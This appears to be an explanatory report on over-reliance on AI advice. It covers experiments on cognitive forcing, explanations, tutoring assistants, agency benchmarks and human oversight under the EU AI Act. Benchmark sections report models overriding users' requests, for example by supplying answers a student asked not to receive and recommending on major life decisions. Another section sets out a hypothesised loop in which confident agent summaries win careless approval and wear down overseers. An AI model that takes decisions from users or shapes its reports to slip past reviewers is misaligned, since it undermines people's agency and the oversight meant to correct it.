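Cognitive forcing functions are features that make people stop and think before they accept a system's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar but healthier. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three-quarters of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw them only after giving their own answer,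 waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

When the AI was wrong, people who were shown its suggestion straight away picked the wrong ingredient it had named 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people in the forcing groups. They picked the right one 8 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent with forcing and 49 per cent among people who had no AI. Forcing therefore prevented a little under half of the drop in correct choices, and the three versions of forcing worked about equally well.

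Over all the questions, however, forcing made almost no difference. People found the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with it and 56 per cent without it, so if they did much better when the AI was wrong, they must have done worse when it was right. The averages imply that with forcing they answered about 67 per cent of the questions correctly when the AI was right, compared with 72 per cent for people who saw the advice immediately.

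People also found the forcing designs more complex. Only those who enjoy effortful thinking clearly liked them less, rating their wish to use the system at 3.44 out of 5 with forcing and 3.75 without it, though summaries usually report the dislike as general. This group also gained the most from forcing.

A pause may work better if it comes only when someone is likely to be careless. In an experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people whose trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds between seeing its recommendation and deciding. This reduced over-reliance and made their decisions more accurate. A ten-second "AI is thinking" message did not make distrustful people more willing to accept good advice.

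Questions can also serve as a forcing function. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. People who had to identify a plan's assumptions missed fewer errors than people who had to answer "what if" questions about changing a step, but neither group did clearly better than people who answered no questions. One of the paper's statistical models links the assumption questions to less accurate feedback, which is hard to reconcile with the simple averages. Participants considered the "what if" questions more helpful, so their opinions would have been a poor guide to choosing a design.

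### Answering first and getting help later

An organisation can measure people's reliance on AI by asking for their own answer before they see the AI's, but doing so may also change that reliance. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors difficult written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Some doctors saw the AI's opinion before giving their own. Others answered using ordinary reference sources, then gave their answers to the AI, which compared them with its own.

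The doctors who answered first scored 75 per cent before consulting the AI and 82 per cent afterwards, while those who saw its opinion first scored 85 per cent. That three-point gap could be due to chance. The difference was clearer on the final diagnosis and next steps, where the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 per cent better. The AI alone scored 87 per cent (90 in the paper's summary), so doctors who kept their own first answers may have scored lower as a result.

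Having doctors answer first may also have affected the AI. Everett and colleagues had told it to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but they saw signs in the transcripts that it did not. An AI that has read a doctor's opinion may repeat it, so the remedy could cause correlation neglect. A bank can avoid the problem by locking in the software's recommendation before the officer enters her own.

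Another option is to let people use a chatbot only after they have worked alone for a while. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to read conflicting documents about a contaminated town and write an essay defending a decision. The essays earned points mainly for valid arguments.

| When people could use the chatbot | Essay score with 10 minutes | Essay score with 30 minutes |
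|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who got the chatbot late did clearly worse than people who had it from the start. With 30 minutes, those with late access did better, although no two of the 30-minute groups differed clearly in their essay scores. There is stronger evidence that the effect of timing depended on how long people had. People with 30 minutes and late access also wrote less one-sided essays than people with no chatbot, while making about as many arguments. So a delay could help a loan officer who has time to study a complicated file, but it might only hurt one who has ninety files to clear that day.

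Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the groups. They would probably not have chosen the best arrangement for themselves.

### Explanations that persuade without informing

Designers have often hoped that an AI's reasons would help people to spot its mistakes. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with about 100 people in each group. In one task, people judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative. People working alone were right 82 per cent of the time, and the AI alone was right 84 per cent of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, better than either alone. Those who also saw the words behind the AI's answer highlighted did no better, at 88 per cent.

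Explanations also had no clear benefit with book reviews or law school questions. Explaining only the AI's preferred answer tended to help when that answer was right and hurt when it was wrong, which means people found the explanations persuasive in both cases. Explanations written by a person did not solve the problem.

Later experiments had similar results. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), wrong suggestions misled both tutors and people recruited online, whether the AI gave only a label or also gave reasons or highlighted text. When the AI gave a wrong label alone, tutors answered wrongly 66 per cent of the time and the online recruits about 76 per cent. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people rejected the AI's advice in 30.5 per cent of trials, and about two-thirds of the advice they rejected was correct. Richer displays changed how often people followed correct advice, but did not detectably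 help them reject wrong advice.

An explanation is most useful when checking it is easier than making the decision. If loan software rejects an applicant because his two payslips name different employers, the loan officer can look at the payslips. If it rejects him because his spending resembles that of people who defaulted, she can only judge whether the explanation sounds plausible, which it usually does.

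A good confidence figure might help more, because the officer could use it to decide which files need a closer look. But Bansal and colleagues first had to correct their AI's figures, which did not match how often it was right. Buijsman and colleagues point out that small changes to an input can make an AI both badly wrong and very confident. If the figure were misleading, she would look closely at the wrong files.

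### Assistants that ask questions

An assistant can also leave the judgement to the user. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) describes an experiment with students in which the assistant asks for evidence, raises objections the student has missed and refuses to make the decision. The best evidence on such assistants comes from education, where the agreed aim is for students to be able to do the work alone.

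*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) summarises a field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which students practised mathematics with ChatGPT. Students with unrestricted access did better during practice but worse in the exam than students who had no AI. A version that gave hints and guiding questions prevented that loss but did not improve exam results over working without AI. Students who want the answer can bypass such a version by opening another chatbot, and the paper also cites evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker students and make them more dependent on the system.

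In one experiment with 704 people, most practised fractions with an AI assistant that gave full solutions only on request. Between problems, some saw a message describing how much help they had asked for and what that meant for their practice. Their odds of asking for a full solution were about half as high as other people's, and their odds of solving each problem in a later test without AI were about 50 per cent higher. Both estimates have wide margins of error that reach or include no effect, so the result needs repeating. People who saw the messages did about as well in the test as people who had practised without AI.

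The message seems to have worked mainly by interrupting a habit. About as many people asked for at least one full solution whether or not they saw it. But after asking for one, people who didn't see the message asked for the next one too in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 56 per cent for those who did.

Maier and colleagues also tried rewarding people for doing more of the work themselves. A correct answer earned 10 points if the person had received no full solution or intermediate result from the assistant, and 1 point if they had received a full solution. People used the assistant less, but their test performance did not clearly improve. Rewards had seemed to help in Shaw and Nave's experiment, but people in that experiment also learned immediately whether their answers were right.

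### What developers ask of their assistants

Developers can build some of this restraint into an assistant's behaviour. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to respect people's right to make their own decisions and to encourage independent thinking. The constitution allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in how to write it, but she probably does if she has said she wants to become a better programmer.

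OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, tells the assistant not to flatter users or pursue an agenda of its own. The assistant can voice concerns about a user's plan but should leave the decision to the user. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section that tells the assistant to support people's ties with others and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance.

Like other tests of endorsement, Anthropic's test has the weakness that a chatbot may have changed the standards a user judges it by. The assistant also has to guess what the user would endorse, often from a single conversation. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could check in with users periodically and remember what they value. This would help an assistant notice when someone had asked for a script every day for a month, but it would also have to store more information about that person's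 private life.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how far 25 models supported their users' agency, meaning a person's capacity to shape their future through their actions. An AI wrote 500 test messages for each of six behaviours, and another AI marked the models' replies. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
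|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for a crucial missing fact | 24.2 |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepts an unusual priority, such as a love of palindromes | 42.1 |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false statement without being asked | 39.6 |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2 |
| Encourage learning | Guides a student who has asked not to be told the answer | 33.5 |
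| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0 |

In the tests on learning, users asked for guidance without the answer, but the typical model explained the method step by step and then gave the answer. On major life decisions, the typical model expressed some hesitation and then recommended what to do.

No developer did well at everything. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at accepting unusual priorities. They scored 59.5 for leaving major decisions to the user, compared with 26.1 for OpenAI's. Newer models were not always better. Some Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 for maintaining social boundaries, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7.

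These scores depend on debatable judgements about what supports agency. A user who has thought about a job offer for weeks may want a straight recommendation, and giving her one need not reduce her control. Human raters disagreed a good deal about the replies, though the AI marker matched their average better than a typical rater did. The tests also used only single messages. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets.

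*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten more recent models in 48,540 simulated six-turn conversations. An AI again played the user and another judged the result. In tests of learning, models showed the desired behaviour in 45.9 per cent of conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in only 16.3 per cent. In tests of agency and purpose, they showed the desired behaviour in 56.0 per cent and avoided the harmful behaviour in 43.9 per cent. They did better on privacy and security, which they handled well in most conversations.

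In the conversations, assistants took over from the users they were helping. One simulated student was writing a psychology paper, and the assistant ended up analysing and interpreting the data for her. When another user was weighing two job offers, the assistant began with a recommendation. Models were also about 27 percentage points less likely to offer teenagers small steps to try by themselves than to offer them to adults.

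Claude Opus 5, released after Anthropic's constitution, avoided the harmful psychological behaviours in 51.5 per cent of conversations. It did not necessarily break its rules in the rest, because the benchmark can count a completed task as harmful where the constitution would allow it. Simulated users also often pressed the models to misbehave. Both benchmarks measure what models do, not whether real people who use the better-scoring models keep more control.

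### When users reward the wrong behaviour

Developers learn partly from what users like, and users may like having a decision made for them. Suppose a company tries two versions of a writing assistant. One asks what the user wants to say before it drafts a difficult email, and 70 per cent of users approve. The other writes the email immediately, and 80 per cent approve. If the company keeps the more popular version, it will have chosen the one that makes more of the user's decisions, even if no one intended that.

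Timing is part of the problem. A user rates the AI's help with an email when it has just saved her ten minutes, long before she finds that she struggles to write one alone. Sharma and colleagues found higher approval for Claude conversations with disempowerment potential, and they conclude that training for short-term satisfaction may weaken people's control over the long term.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a version of this loop for AI agents. A tired person approves an agent's plan because the summary sounds confident. If the developer counts that approval as success, later training favours confident summaries, which make careless approval more likely. Each step is plausible, but the loop remains a hypothesis. The one scoring model that Sharma and colleagues tested hardly favoured disempowering replies.

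A developer that ignored users' approval would have to decide for itself what is good for people who have said they want something else. A company could instead ask for a second rating a month later, or let people try both versions and then choose. Either method would come closer to measuring what people endorse on reflection, but would still not detect a change in the standard people judge by.

### Overseers who lose the ability to oversee

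Organisations often respond to worries about AI by putting a person in charge of it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this can be self-defeating, because overseeing an agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires. The overseer has to pursue her own goal while following and approving a long series of the agent's actions. She gets less practice at the task, understands less of what the agent is doing and begins to judge its work by how fluent it sounds. Eventually she is least able to step in when something unusual happens. Bainbridge made the same argument in 1983 about industrial plants.

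The claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" is stronger than the evidence supports. The Polish colonoscopy study is consistent with it, but the later Norwegian and Japanese studies found no clear loss of skill among experienced doctors. Much of the other evidence concerns people who use AI to do a task, and few studies have followed people who supervise agents for months. The claim about attention has better support, from the cockpit experiments.

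Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of measures, including planted errors. Several make a reviewer stop and think at chosen points. She could record her own view before she sees the agent's, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before she approves a consequential step. To avoid wearing her out, the agent could group minor actions into a single review and let software check whatever needs no judgement.

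Under other proposals, staff would take enforced breaks and regularly alternate between doing a task with AI and without it. Nobody would oversee a system if they stood to gain from approving it, and managers would stop rewarding staff for the amount of work alone. One advantage of these measures is that they do not rely on reviewers noticing their own fatigue.

Most of these remedies are untested with AI agents, but a 1996 experiment supports the idea of taking turns. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy had volunteers monitor an automated engine display during simulated flights. Those who took over the task for ten minutes and then handed it back caught more of the automation's failures afterwards than those who had only watched.

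Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections, one of which is that the harm will fade as users adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that someone using a search engine judges a page, while someone overseeing an agent authorises actions as they happen, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The comparison is fair, though rapid change could also remove some of the errors that overseers now have to catch.

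Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and records would help, but disagree with those who think they will be enough. They argue that explanations can mislead people and that no display cures the fatigue of a long shift. The experiments on explanations support them on this point.

The most radical objection to human oversight is that well-aligned AI will make it unnecessary. Defenders of oversight answer that nobody has yet shown such reliability, and that people's goals conflict, so even a flexible system will sometimes fail somebody. Training on human preferences also cannot solve the problem if the raters have stopped paying attention. These are good reasons not to remove oversight now, but they are weaker for a narrow task where tests show that the system beats any available reviewer.

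### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, which include most software that assesses people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to interpret the output, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse a result, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

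Awareness offers modest protection. Warnings about an AI's bias have often failed, and Skitka's students still made many errors even after an explanation that helped them. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two people to separately confirm a match from certain remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it. But adding a co-pilot made no difference to errors in Skitka's simulator, so a second reviewer may help only if she works independently.

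The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Data protection law, the basis for the SCHUFA ruling, applies in the meantime.

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, objects to the whole approach. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. The rules may then make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the official who checks it. When something goes wrong, that official gets the blame instead of the people who chose the system. The Polish job centres, where caseworkers could change any result but rarely did, show how this could happen.

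Green wants an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, before it submits the plan for public approval. He does not conclude that governments should automate the decision completely. An agency could provide some of the evidence about oversight by planting errors and publishing how many its reviewers catch.

Human oversight sometimes works as intended, which is a possible reply to Green. Virginia's judges regularly departed from computed scores, and an applicant can argue with a named official. But in both cases oversight depends on the judge or official having the time and independence to disagree, so these examples support Green's demand for evidence more than they weaken it.

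### When a remedy makes decisions worse

Some of these measures take little time. A ten-second pause on each of 2,000 loan files adds less than six hours a year to an officer's work. The same pause would add more than half an hour a day for a programmer who approves 200 agent actions daily, and might tempt her to switch approvals off.

Unaided practice takes time and can also lead to more mistakes. If the software is right on 95 per cent of files and the officer on 85 per cent, having her do 100 live files a year alone would add about ten mistakes. The bank could have her practise on old files instead, though this would still take up her time.

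Forcing people to think can also lower accuracy when the AI is good, so a check that once helped can start to do harm as AI improves. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, it raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on questions where the AI was wrong and apparently lowered it by about five where the AI was right. If people always reacted this way, forcing would help overall only when the AI was wrong more than about one time in five. With an AI that was wrong 5 per cent of the time, it would lower overall accuracy by nearly four points. The five-point loss comes from rounded averages and may be partly chance, so the one-in-five threshold is very rough.

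This is a reason to use friction selectively. Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision, but a bank would first need to know which cases those are. If its records show that officers usually judge self-employed applicants better than the software does and salaried applicants worse, it could ask officers for an independent answer only on the self-employed. Its lending decisions would probably improve, but the software would still make most of them.
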